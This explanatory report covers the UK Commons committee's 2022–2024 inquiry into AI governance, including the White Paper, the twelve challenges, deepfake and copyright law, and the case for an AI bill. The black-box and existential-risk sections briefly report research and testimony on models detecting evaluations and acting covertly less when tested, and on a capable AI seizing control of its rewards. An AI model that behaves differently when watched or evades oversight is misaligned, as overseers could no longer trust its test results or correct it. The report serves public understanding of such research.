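# The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's inquiry into the governance of AI, 2022–2024

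## What was the inquiry, and what policy did it examine?

Between October 2022 and May 2024, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee of the House of Commons, the elected chamber of the UK Parliament, investigated how Britain should govern artificial intelligence (AI). Its eleven members came from three parties. They questioned 33 witnesses, received more than 100 written submissions and published an interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), and a final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). For most of that time they examined one policy, the government's plan for existing regulators, such as the data protection and financial watchdogs, to deal with AI under the laws they already had. The committee wanted to know whether that would be enough.

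### What a select committee can do

A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs that takes evidence on the work of a government department and makes recommendations. UK Parliament's guide *Select Committees* gives its remit as the department's spending, policies and administration. Every department has a committee of up to 11 members, who choose their own subjects. According to the Institute for Government, a London think tank, nobody on the government payroll may sit on one, but former ministers may. Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired this committee, was a former business secretary. When each of the two reports came out, the Conservatives held six of the eleven seats, Labour four and the Scottish National Party one. At a full meeting, the committee could therefore criticise the Conservative government only if some Conservative MPs agreed.

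The committee's strongest power is to summon witnesses. The Commons gives its departmental committees the right to "send for persons, papers and records", and Hannah White, also of the Institute for Government, notes that this lets them compel people in the UK to attend and answer questions. They cannot compel MPs, members of the House of Lords or the Crown, which includes ministers. Michelle Donelan, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, nevertheless appeared on 13 December 2023. According to the committee's transcript, Clark opened by asking whether the government would introduce an AI bill during that session of Parliament, as the committee had called for in August, and she replied, "No." The committee could question her in public and criticise her answer, but it could not make her change it.

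Once the committee's members agree a report, they publish it with their recommendations, and the government replies in writing, normally within two months. The government can accept a recommendation, reject it or say that it is already doing something similar. Ministers either publish the reply as a command paper (a document presented to Parliament) or send it to the committee, which prints it as a "special report" and may add comments or call more witnesses. The committee published both government replies in this inquiry as special reports.

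In its guidance for witnesses, the House of Commons says that the government "must" respond, which slightly overstates the practice. In June 2026 a member of the Women and Equalities Committee complained in the chamber that a reply from the Department of Health and Social Care was two months overdue. The Deputy Speaker, in Hansard's *Point of Order* (2026), called the two-month limit a long-standing convention and said she had no power to make the department reply. A select committee therefore has evidence, publicity and, usually, a published answer, but anything further depends on whether ministers find its argument persuasive or its criticism embarrassing.

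### The White Paper of March 2023

The government had published only an outline of its AI policy when the committee began its inquiry. The department then responsible for digital matters had put forward the outline in July 2022, and Computer Weekly's *Parliamentary committee launches inquiry into AI governance* described it as a response to overlaps, inconsistencies and gaps in the existing rules. Ministers promised a fuller version by the end of that year. Donelan presented it to Parliament on 29 March 2023 as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's White Paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). A White Paper sets out government policy, often with a view to legislating later.

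The government's white paper proposed regulating uses of AI rather than the technology itself. For example, the government thought a chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis. It also declined to write a legal definition of AI, because it expected any definition to go out of date soon. Instead, it identified two features that make AI difficult to regulate. AI is adaptive, in that it learns patterns people may not be able to follow, which makes its outcomes hard to explain. It is also autonomous, in that it can make decisions without a person's continuing control, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for them.

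Regulators were to work from five principles:

- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should function reliably and securely throughout their working lives, and the organisations responsible should keep identifying and managing the risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to learn when, how and for what purpose an organisation uses AI and, to a degree that fits the risk, how the system reaches its decisions.
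- Fairness: AI systems should not undermine anyone's legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance: there should be effective oversight, with clear lines of responsibility from the developer to the organisation that uses the system.
- Contestability and redress: people should be able to challenge a decision that harms them or creates a material risk of harm.

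The government described its approach as non-statutory. It would issue the principles without making them law and ask existing regulators to apply them with the powers and money they already had. It ruled out a new AI regulator because it thought one would cause confusion and interfere with the work of existing expert bodies. It also argued that imposing rigid legal duties early could hold back innovation and slow the state's response to changes in the technology. The department acknowledged that people would gain no new rights or routes to redress at this stage, so the fifth principle could help a person only where existing law gave grounds for a challenge.

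Some regulators had worried before publication that they had no legal basis for taking the principles into account, because a regulator can act only within the powers that Parliament has given it. The government expected to address this by introducing a due regard duty, a legal obligation on regulators to consider the principles, after a trial period and "when parliamentary time allows". The duty would have been fairly light. A regulator would have had to show that it had considered each principle, but could then have decided that its sector needed no action. Ministers also kept the option of dropping the duty if the voluntary approach worked.

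The White Paper proposed central functions to support the regulatory framework, run at first from inside government. Officials would monitor whether the framework was working, keep a register of AI risks across the economy, watch for new developments and look for risks that no regulator covered. They would also help regulators interpret the principles consistently, advise businesses and the public, and track how British rules fitted with those of other countries. The White Paper also proposed a "sandbox", in which several regulators would together advise a firm on getting a new product to market.

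### One hiring tool, three regulators

To illustrate the need for coordination, the department used a fictional company, Good AI Recruitment Limited, which sells software that reads application forms and shortlists candidates. If the software has learned from past hiring decisions to rank women below equally qualified men, that discrimination may breach the Equality Act 2010, which the Equality and Human Rights Commission oversees. The software also processes personal data, so it must comply with data protection law, which requires fair processing and restricts fully automated decisions. The Information Commissioner's Office oversees that law. The Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate also has an interest because the company provides recruitment services.

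A rejected candidate might not know which of the three bodies to write to, and the company could meet one body's requirements but breach another's. Under the White Paper, the government would support and encourage the three to write joint guidance on what the company should tell applicants, how it should test for bias and how a candidate could contest a decision. This is sensible, but the policy did not oblige them to produce the guidance or settle which should act first if they disagreed.

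Hiring is also a comparatively easy case, because three regulators already cover part of it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are harder. The department accepted that they were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit, but it judged specific regulation premature and promised to monitor them closely. It also found that many regulators lacked enough technical expertise in AI. It left several other issues outside the framework, including access to data and computing power, and the balance between AI developers and the people whose work they train on. The committee still took evidence on the last of these, and it included access to data, access to computing power and copyright among the twelve challenges it named.

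### How the committee gathered its evidence

The committee announced the inquiry on 20 October 2022, according to UKAuthority's *Impact of AI on the public sector select committee inquiry launched*. The announcement focused on biased algorithms and on how people could challenge automated decisions. The inquiry's official page, UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, gives 25 November as the deadline for written evidence. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, so evidence submitted on time could not address the product that would dominate public discussion of AI for the next year. The committee relied on its hearings and some late submissions to catch up.

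Those hearings began on 25 January 2023. The transcript of that day, *Oral evidence* (2023), is published under the committee's old name, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee. It became the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee after the government created a department of that name in February. The first witnesses were Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, and Michael Cohen, a doctoral student there. Google, Microsoft and BT sent executives in February. Medical researchers followed, then a school science teacher and specialists in education and examinations, who gave evidence on the day the White Paper came out. In May the committee heard from the head of the trade body UK Music, the general secretary of the performers' union Equity, copyright lawyers and the Metropolitan Police's director of intelligence.

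The committee had heard 24 witnesses by the time of its interim report, none of them a minister or regulator. The Information Commissioner's Office and two government departments had sent written evidence, but the committee first judged the White Paper before questioning in person, in this inquiry, anyone who would have to carry out the policy. On 25 October 2023 the members questioned the Information Commissioner, the chief executive of the communications regulator Ofcom, and senior staff from the competition and financial regulators and from the forum through which the digital regulators coordinate. On 8 November they questioned Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for that month's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The hearings ended on 13 December with evidence from Donelan and her most senior official. By then the members had asked 822 numbered questions over nine days.

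The written submissions came from an even wider range of organisations, including Rolls-Royce, the Trades Union Congress, the civil liberties group Liberty, the Nutrition Society, a project called Pupils 2 Parliament and Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. OpenAI is not on the list of witnesses or the list of submissions. The members also travelled to Boston and Washington, D.C., where they met public bodies, companies and research institutions, and to Brussels to meet European Union institutions.

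The committee agreed the interim report on 19 July 2023 and published it on 31 August. ChatGPT wrote the opening paragraph, a smooth and rather empty passage about the "multifaceted landscape of AI governance", when asked for a 100-word introduction to a select committee report on the subject. The committee disclosed this in the next paragraph. The members thought the passage captured some of their themes, but also showed that the technology was "not yet a perfect substitute" for existing ways of working.

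### A final report agreed in election week

On 22 May 2024 the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, called a general election for 4 July. Select committees lapse when Parliament dissolves, so the members had days to finish their report. The minutes of their meeting on 23 May list five of the eleven members as present, all Conservatives. Stephen Metcalfe chaired in place of Clark. The five agreed all 211 paragraphs, and the minutes show no vote against any paragraph. Eight members, three of them Labour, had attended to agree the interim report.

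The low attendance was probably due more to the election than to any disagreement over the text, since MPs had just learned that they had six weeks to campaign. Still, the final report is a weaker expression of cross-party agreement than its predecessor. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin wrote in *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* that the committee had "rushed out" the report. Publication was certainly hurried, but the drafting seems to have been less so. Several recommendations address the current government "or its successor", as members might write if they expected an election but didn't know its date.

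The report came out on 28 May. A two-month deadline for responding would have expired more than three weeks after polling day, so the next government would have to answer the report. The committee therefore stated that its conclusions applied to "whoever is in Government after the General Election". Clark presented them as an agenda for the new government in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's press release, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*.

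Neither reply met the two-month convention. *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the UK* (Whittaker, 2023), from the law firm Burges Salmon, gave 31 October 2023 as the due date for the reply to the interim report, and the reply came about two weeks late. The reply to the final report took more than seven months. The table's dates up to May 2024 follow UK Parliament's list of the inquiry's publications, plus the White Paper and the government's response to its public consultation, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*.

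| Date | Event or document |
|---|---|
| 20 October 2022 | Launch of the inquiry |
| 29 March 2023 | White Paper |
| 31 August 2023 | Interim report (HC 1769) |
| 10 November 2023 | Committee's letter to the Secretary of State |
| 16 November 2023 | Conservative government's reply to the interim report (HC 248) |
| 24 November 2023 | Secretary of State's answer to the committee's letter |
| February 2024 | Government response to the White Paper consultation |
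| 28 May 2024 | Final report (HC 38) |
| January 2025 | Labour government's reply to the final report (HC 591) |

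## What were the twelve challenges, and what answers did the committee propose?

In its interim report, the committee set out twelve problems that any system for governing AI would have to deal with. It asked the government to explain how it would address each one, but mostly did not offer solutions because it thought the best responses were not yet obvious. In its final report, the committee proposed an answer to each, calling these answers "provisional illustrations of what policy might be" and its "starter for ten", a British expression for a first attempt.

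| Challenge | The problem in 2023 | The proposed answer in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | AI can introduce or perpetuate biases that society finds unacceptable | Developers and users of AI must reduce the effects of biased data, not merely acknowledge the bias |
| Privacy | AI can identify people and use their personal information in ways the public does not want | Data protection rules must keep up with AI and strike the right balance |
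| Misrepresentation | People can use AI to fake someone's behaviour, opinions or character | Hold to account those who do this and those who let it go unchallenged |
| Access to data | The most powerful AI needs very large datasets, which few organisations hold | Give researchers and firms access to data, and manage it responsibly |
| Access to compute | Powerful AI needs a great deal of computing power, which few organisations can get | Widen access to computing power |
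| Black box | Some models cannot explain their results, which makes transparency hard to require | Accept that some models will stay unexplainable, and check their outputs |
| Open source | Open code may help transparency and innovation; private code may concentrate market power but make harms easier to regulate | Aim for a diverse, competitive market with room for both |
| Copyright | Some AI uses other people's work, and policy must establish and enforce their rights | The government should broker a solution based on licensing |
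| Liability | If someone does harm with AI, the developer or provider may or may not be liable | Government and regulators should help to settle this, not only the courts |
| Employment | AI will disrupt jobs | Use education as the main tool |
| International coordination | AI is global, so countries must develop its governance together | Cooperate, but do not aim for a global regime |
| Existential | Some people think AI is a major threat to human life; if so, governance must protect national security | Do not ignore the risk, but concentrate on present harms |

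Some of the committee's answers included specific proposals. It wanted firms to have AI tools independently tested for bias before using them and to publish figures on bias in the results, much as companies report their pay gaps. It suggested a National Data Bank to give start-ups access to anonymised public data, including some from the NHS and the BBC. On privacy, it told regulators to publish guidance on "the right balance" and to penalise firms that missed it, but left them to decide what that balance was. The committee took more definite positions on opaque models, deepfakes, copyright and existential risk, and later events have tested all four.

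### Black-box models

A large AI model learns billions of numerical settings from data, and usually even its developers cannot trace how those settings produce a particular answer. Witnesses disagreed about whether to accept this. Sir Nigel Shadbolt, an Oxford computer scientist, told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in 2023 that it was "a counsel of despair" to suppose that future models would inevitably be opaque. A group of medical researchers in Birmingham pointed out that other parts of medicine are fairly opaque too, and thought explanations desirable but not essential for a product that had proved safe and effective.

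By 2024 the committee's view was closer to the Birmingham group's. It asked regulators to accept "the impossibility of total explainability" and to prioritise testing what models produce, while still trying to find out how they produce it. It also doubted that a "human in the loop", a person who checks the model's decisions, could always keep up with a powerful model. Yet the same report recommended that trained people always review AI decisions in areas such as insurance and recruitment. The two positions are hard to reconcile, because a reviewer who cannot tell why the software rejected an applicant can only redo the work or accept the decision unchecked.

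The committee had heard a good example of output testing. The National Physical Laboratory measured the accuracy of the facial recognition software that the Metropolitan Police uses. Tony Mansfield, a scientist there, said the results depended on the threshold, the degree of similarity at which the software reports a match. The software began to show bias against Black people at low thresholds, though he believed the police were using higher ones. The campaign group Big Brother Watch disputed this. It said the bias became statistically significant below 0.6, and that the police had often used lower thresholds, down to 0.55 in 2017 and 2018. So the test found a real fault, but a good result at one threshold did not mean the software would be unbiased at another.

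Manish Patel, who runs the medical AI firm Jiva.ai, gave the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee a reason to look inside models as well. He described a model that seemed to detect breast cancer in scans with great accuracy. A company analysed which part of the image the model relied on and found that it was reading the diagnosis, which was visible in a corner of the scan. More tests on scans with the same labels would still have produced excellent scores.

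Michael Cohen, the Oxford doctoral student who appeared at the same hearing, argued that a system much cleverer than people would avoid alarming them while they could still switch it off, so tests would not help much in predicting a catastrophe. In January 2023 this was speculation, but researchers have since found early signs of something like it. Joe Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. Bronson Schoen and colleagues, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), found that models acted covertly less often when they took a situation to be a test.

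Despite these findings, regulators still have to test outputs, as the committee advised, because nobody can fully explain most large models. But a good score may partly reflect the model detecting that it is being tested, so the committee should probably have put more weight on the second half of its recommendation, which was to find out how models reach their answers.

### Deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording of a real person. The committee considered sexual deepfakes, which mostly targeted women and girls, and political ones, such as a fake video in which Keir Starmer, then Leader of the Opposition, promoted an investment scheme.

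The government was already acting on the first kind. Sharing a sexual deepfake without consent was an offence, and on 15 May 2024 MPs added an amendment to the Criminal Justice Bill that would have made creating one an offence too. The committee welcomed the amendment and told the next government to introduce similar provisions if the bill did not pass before the election. The bill did not pass in time.

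Parliament returned to the matter in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which made it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent or to ask someone else to create one. Asking is an offence even if nobody produces the image, according to DLA Piper's *How the law is catching up with AI 'deepfakes'* (2026). But ministers had to bring the section into force separately, and they did not do so for months. The law firm Wiggin (2026) attributed their eventual decision to the controversy over people using Grok, an AI tool on the social network X, to make sexualised edits of images. The Ministry of Justice's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought the offences into force on 6 February 2026, nearly 21 months after the original amendment.

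Later measures went beyond the person who makes the image. Hanson and Levitt (2026), in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, repeated a government plan to make both offences "priority offences" under the Online Safety Act 2023, a category for which online platforms have heavier duties. The Crime and Policing Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill 2025* factsheets. Section 99 deals with software that strips the clothes from pictures of real people, and Kingsley Napley (2026), another law firm, described its target as the providers and distributors of such tools. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) lists other relevant measures:

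- Platforms must take down intimate images within 48 hours of a report that the person did not consent.
- Nobody may possess or supply AI models built to produce child sexual abuse material.
- Ministers may extend the Online Safety Act to AI chatbots that it does not yet cover.

The committee eventually got everything it asked for on sexual deepfakes, and more. DLA Piper's lawyers think the law's success will depend mainly on enforcement, which is difficult because offenders online are often anonymous. That is probably why Parliament then turned to toolmakers and platforms, which are easier to find.

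There has been less progress on other fakes. The committee wanted a public awareness campaign, and it wanted regulators to fine platforms that were slow to remove election deepfakes and to hold their senior managers personally liable. In the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ministers acknowledged that existing law does not cover every case of copying a person's voice or face without permission, and said they would consider a new right to control such copies. They planned a consultation for summer 2026. On 13 October Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee on culture and media, was still asking the minister for creative industries when it would begin, in a letter titled *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026).

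### Copyright

Developers train AI models on enormous quantities of text, images and music, much of it under copyright. In February 2023 the government withdrew a plan to let anyone copy such work for computer analysis without the owner's permission, whatever the purpose. The Intellectual Property Office, a government agency, then brought together technology firms, creative industries and researchers to write a voluntary code. It expected a draft by the end of July 2023, but by February 2024 the group had failed to agree on one.

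The committee thought the stalemate suited developers, who could go on using copyright work without limit or payment. Jamie Njoku-Goodwin, the head of UK Music, had told members he had no evidence of AI companies asking for licences to train on music. In its final report the committee said it seemed "inevitable" that a settlement would include payment for past infringements and a licensing system for future use. It also expected a new authority to run the scheme. If the two sides could not agree, the committee said, the government should enforce a solution in cooperation with other countries.

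That last condition is the weakest part of the plan. Ministers noted in the UK government's copyright report that developers often train their models in countries with more permissive copyright law. A strict British rule might encourage more of them to do so, and the committee did not explain why those countries would help Britain enforce licences. It also wrote of past "infringements" before the courts had settled whether training on copyright work is infringement. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, the photo agency Getty Images failed to persuade the High Court that Stability AI, an image-generator company, had infringed its copyright in Britain, and then went to the Court of Appeal.

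The Labour government, by contrast, at first preferred an exception that would let developers train on copyright work unless the owner opted out. This was one of four options in a consultation it opened in December 2024. The consultation received 11,520 responses, and only 3% of respondents backed the opt-out, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026). The proposal also caused a long dispute between the Lords and the Commons over the bill that became the Data (Use and Access) Act. The compromise that ended the dispute was a promise to publish a report and an economic impact assessment by 18 March 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright* (2026).

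On that date the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, announced that the government "no longer has a preferred option". Ministers said they would not change copyright law until they were confident that reform would serve both the creative industries and AI development. They would not intervene in the licensing market for now, and would work with industry on best practice for disclosing training data. In *Protect creators' rights*, a parliamentary petition with more than 10,000 signatures, Phelan asked for a legal duty to disclose that data. The government responded on 27 August by pointing to its review of best practice. In her October letter, Dinenage asked which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright.

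Part of the committee's forecast has come true abroad. Anthropic, an American AI company, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a US claim over its use of books. Koopman (2026), in *Anthropic payout piles pressure on UK ministers in AI copyright row*, reported that publishers were using the settlement to press British ministers to make licensing compulsory. The settlement covers past use, but it resulted from a lawsuit and involves only one developer. Britain still had no licensing framework or new authority. The committee was right that talks alone would not produce a deal, but too confident that the government would step in when they failed.

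### Existential risk and international coordination

At the first hearing Cohen compared training an AI system to training an animal with treats. A dog will do as its owner wants for a treat, but if it finds the treat cupboard it can help itself. A bear would probably take the bag of treats by force. He argued that a sufficiently capable system that learns from rewards would likewise do best by seizing control of the rewards and using all the energy it could get to guard them, leaving none for people. He told the MPs that superhuman AI "could kill everyone". He thought this danger applied only to systems that make long-term plans using a learned model of the world, and that the law could prohibit those while leaving most of AI's valuable uses alone. He saw a small chance of such a system within five years and some chance that it would take more than sixty.

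Michael Osborne, the Oxford professor who gave evidence alongside Cohen, also called the bleak scenario realistic. He said that AI could pose as much risk to people as people had posed to the dodo. His greatest worry was an arms race in which companies and countries abandoned caution to get ahead. Both men thought that governments could cooperate if they understood the danger. Osborne pointed to the control of nuclear weapons. Cohen asked the members to imagine a button on Mars that was labelled "geopolitical dominance" but would actually kill everyone, and argued that no country that understood this would race to reach it.

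Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative member, told Cohen that his scenario was unrealistic. The committee as a whole was more careful. Its interim report presented the two men's evidence alongside the views of sceptics such as Joelle Pineau of Meta, who thought that talk of human-level AI left too little room for other discussion. But the committee had already written in an earlier chapter that nobody should see AI as creating "sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions". It argued that people instruct a model and use what it produces, as they do with other technologies.

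In 2024 the members endorsed the White Paper's description of existential risk as "high impact but low probability". They wanted regulators to focus on present harms and the national security agencies to lead on existential risk, with support from the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. This division is reasonable because a regulator of broadcasting or personal data is badly placed to judge whether people could lose control of AI.

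The committee gave much less support for its estimate of probability. It offered no figure or timescale, and just before endorsing the phrase it quoted a scientific report, prepared for that month's AI summit in Seoul, that found no consensus among experts on how likely such risks were. A House of Lords committee made a more specific forecast, which can be checked over time. IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus* quotes its judgement that existential risks would almost certainly not appear within three years and were highly unlikely to do so within ten. The Commons committee said only that international meetings should discuss the risk if it became more acute, and did not say what would show that it had.

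The committee grew more sceptical of global rules between its two reports. In 2023 it wrote that the development of AI governance "must be an international undertaking". In 2024 it welcomed further summits on safety but doubted that a global regime was "either realistic or desirable". In the meantime, its members had seen countries compete for advantage. For example, G42, a leading AI developer in the United Arab Emirates, had promised to stop using Chinese hardware suppliers to protect its links with American partners, and Microsoft had then invested $1.5 billion in it. The committee thought differences between national rules were inevitable and might reflect healthy economic competition.

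That argument is persuasive for hiring software or medical devices, but it does not address Osborne's claim that competition is the source of the danger. Rivalry between states makes a treaty harder to agree, but if he is right, it also makes one more necessary. British ministers have since moved some way towards his position by proposing, in November 2026, the Manchester Compact, an international agreement on human control of AI.

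The committee's remark ruling out self-improvement has held up worst, and it was odd even then. Seven paragraphs earlier, the members had quoted the researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 hoping to make machines that could "improve themselves". By 2024 the members were quoting the AI Safety Institute's plan to examine whether AI systems could "create more powerful AI models".

AI now does a substantial part of that work. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could reduce ten faults, including deception, in small AI models. The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced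 researchers.

The committee's statement still holds if it refers only to a machine rewriting itself alone, because people supervised the work at Anthropic. But using models to help build their successors is a form of self-improvement, and it does not fit the committee's description of AI as a tool that merely assists people. The members could have left the possibility open without predicting a date. Osborne had told them at the first hearing that "there is no law that says that AI will always be limited".

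## Did the committee think Britain could manage without an AI law?

In August 2023 the committee thought Britain needed an AI law soon to support its existing regulators. By May 2024 it thought the law could wait, provided that the next government was ready to legislate. It supported the use of existing regulators throughout.

### The case for a bill in 2023

In its interim report, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the King's Speech of November 2023, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for the coming session of Parliament. The committee gave three reasons. Ministers had said they expected to give regulators a due regard duty, which required an Act. If ministers did not legislate in that session, an election would come first and a law was unlikely before late 2025. Meanwhile, the European Union and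 the United States would write rules that became the default elsewhere.

The first premise came from the government's own White Paper, so ministers disputed the urgency instead. Sunak had told a committee of senior MPs in July that the government could probably do "lots of this without legislation". The King's Speech on 7 November contained no AI bill, and the government replied to the committee on 16 November. According to the law firm Wiggin's *Governance of AI Report*, ministers agreed with the twelve challenges but wanted to learn more about AI's capabilities and risks before legislating. They pointed to the Bletchley summit, the new AI Safety Institute and a Whitehall team that would monitor AI risks. Bristows, another law firm, complained in its *AI Governance Update* that much of the reply repeated earlier announcements.

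When Donelan gave evidence on 13 December, Clark pressed her on how a one-clause bill could stifle innovation if it only required regulators to consider the government's own principles, according to the committee's transcript. She answered that regulators had to follow legislation anyway, and that it would be "very peculiar" to pass a bill on just that aspect of AI. She added that the White Paper had not promised to introduce the duty on regulators within that Parliament or on its own. She accepted that every country would have to legislate eventually.

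This did not answer Clark's question. A law regulating how developers build their models might well discourage some of them, but the due regard duty would have applied to regulators and required little of them. Donelan made a better point when she suggested that a bill creating only this duty would leave out most of what people wanted from an AI law. The committee had not identified a harm that the duty would prevent, and relied mainly on ministers' statement that they would introduce the duty.

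Donelan said that a British law took about a year to pass on average and that the next generation of AI models would arrive within six months. Testing could therefore begin before any law was passed. That was a fair argument about frontier AI, but the committee's bill concerned the regulators. Her estimate also raises doubt about whether that bill had time to pass, because Parliament dissolved less than seven months after the King's Speech. A single clause with opposition support might have passed in that time, though the much larger Criminal Justice Bill, from the same session, did not. The committee's forecast of an AI law in late 2025 was too optimistic, since Britain still had no AI Act in December 2026.

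### Would Brussels and Washington set the rules?

The third premise rested on a comparison with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. The committee warned in an August 2023 press release, *AI offers significant opportunities but twelve governance challenges must be addressed*, that other countries find it hard to deviate from such an approach once it is established. A company that must follow strict rules in a large market may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere.

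The EU was then negotiating its AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as emotion recognition in workplaces except for medical or safety reasons. It permits high-risk uses, including recruitment software, if the provider manages the risks, keeps records and arranges human oversight. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to test them and report to the government. The committee's final report describes those duties correctly in one paragraph, but its conclusions on the same chapter treat the order as binding only on federal bodies.

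Donelan thought Britain was ahead of both the EU and the United States. She called the EU's risk categories "quite a blunt tool" and said that its AI Office would take two to three years to become fully functional, while Britain's institute could already test models. She thought the American order complemented British policy.

Later events have mostly gone against the committee's prediction that foreign AI rules would be hard to displace, as the US and the EU have themselves revoked or postponed some of the most important ones. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was signed. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the EU's duties for high-risk AI to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

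The premise was partly right. Other parts of the EU Act took effect in 2025, including its bans and its rules for general-purpose models, and a British company with European customers must follow them whatever Parliament decides. But the committee's bill would not have changed that. It would have required regulators such as Ofcom and the Information Commissioner to consider five principles, and a foreign government could not adopt that duty in place of the EU Act. If Britain wanted to set an international standard, it needed rules for companies, which the committee had not proposed.

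By May 2024 the members were less worried. They accepted that the size of the American and European markets might still lead other countries to follow their approaches, but thought Britain was entitled to its own and should borrow from the others where useful.

### The government's conditions for legislating

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its response to the White Paper consultation on 6 February 2024. Many respondents had seen benefits in a statutory duty on regulators, but the department kept the non-statutory approach because of its "critical adaptability". It said it would review that choice in light of the regulators' own plans and a study of their powers.

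It was more open to legislation on the most capable general-purpose models. It acknowledged that many regulators could struggle to enforce existing rules against the companies building them. It also acknowledged that commercial incentives might not always match the public good, and that voluntary arrangements would be much harder to run if more firms built such models. It expected every country to need binding rules eventually, and set three conditions for introducing them in Britain:

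- Existing safeguards are no longer adequate, and ministers have identified targeted measures that would reduce the risks.
- Ministers are not confident that all the relevant companies will carry out voluntary measures effectively, and existing legal powers cannot deal with the risks.
- Ministers are confident that mandatory measures would significantly reduce the risks without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

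Each condition is reasonable, but together they committed the government to very little. They contained no figures or deadlines, and ministers would decide whether the conditions had been met. The committee quoted the first two in its final report and omitted the third, which gives ministers the most room to refuse. Under it, a government could conclude that voluntary measures had failed and still decline to legislate because a law might harm innovation.

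### From a bill to readiness for one

Clark's response to the February paper was milder than his questioning in December. In the committee's *AI regulatory gap analysis a welcome first step*, he said the government was right to keep legislation under review and noted that it had acknowledged a law might be needed in future, "as our interim Report suggested may be the case". The interim report had been much firmer, asking for a bill within about three months.

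In its final report, the committee now said that the next government should "stand ready" to legislate if regulators, existing law and voluntary commitments proved insufficient. It asked ministers to explain what would trigger a decision to legislate, including any measures of a model's performance or of the computing power used to train it. It also asked them to report to Parliament every quarter on how well the current approach was working and whether the criteria had been met. Both steps would make the government's readiness easier to check.

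The department had already suggested using computing power and capability tests to decide which developers a future law should cover. The committee wanted similar measures to help decide when to pass one. That is harder, because a more powerful model is not by itself evidence that existing safeguards have failed. The quarterly reviews were probably the better idea. Ministers would still have set the criteria and judged their own performance, but they would have had to explain in each review why they thought voluntary commitments were enough.

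The election partly explains the change. By late May the outgoing government had no time to pass a bill. But the committee addressed its recommendations to the next government, and it could have asked for a bill in that government's first session. It asked for one only if a review of regulators' powers showed that legislation was necessary. The due regard duty, the basis of the case in 2023, no longer appeared in its recommendations on legislation.

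Some members had probably never been keen on an AI law. Metcalfe, who later chaired the meeting that agreed the final report, told Donelan in December that he was "quite pleased" the King's Speech contained no AI bill, because people calling for a law could not tell him what should be in it. The February paper may also have made compromise easier, since ministers now accepted that binding rules would come eventually.

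On balance, the committee retreated from its 2023 position, and the timetable made this less noticeable. Labour ministers replied in January 2025 that they agreed with the committee that AI-specific legislation was required, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). That was closer to the committee's 2023 position than to its final one.

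### Did regulators have the powers they needed?

Whether Britain could manage without a new AI law depended heavily on its regulators. The committee found problems with their powers, coordination and resources.

The committee had asked in 2023 for a regulatory gap analysis. In December Donelan said her department was looking at the matter continuously, but not "as formally" as Clark wanted. Sarah Munby, the department's most senior official, said officials were reviewing the regulators systematically. She thought most already had the basic powers they needed and mainly lacked guidance on how to apply them to AI. For example, data protection law already required fairness, so the Information Commissioner could explain what fairness meant for an AI system without a new power.

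That method is unlikely to reveal much about areas with no regulator, because it relies on conversations with existing ones. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies data and AI, had looked for such areas in July 2023. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reports that the institute found no comprehensive monitoring of recruitment and employment, uneven oversight of education and policing, and many central government activities that were not directly covered by any regulator. Lawyers working for the institute found that general laws on data protection and equality often failed to protect people in these areas or give them an effective remedy.

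The department's February paper described a fictional accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier, which built it on a foreign company's model. The tool rejects a well-qualified candidate because the underlying model learned from biased employment records. Under equality law, the accountancy firm would usually be responsible, although it may have been the least able of the three companies to find the fault. Better guidance might make the firm more careful, but it would not make the model's developer liable.

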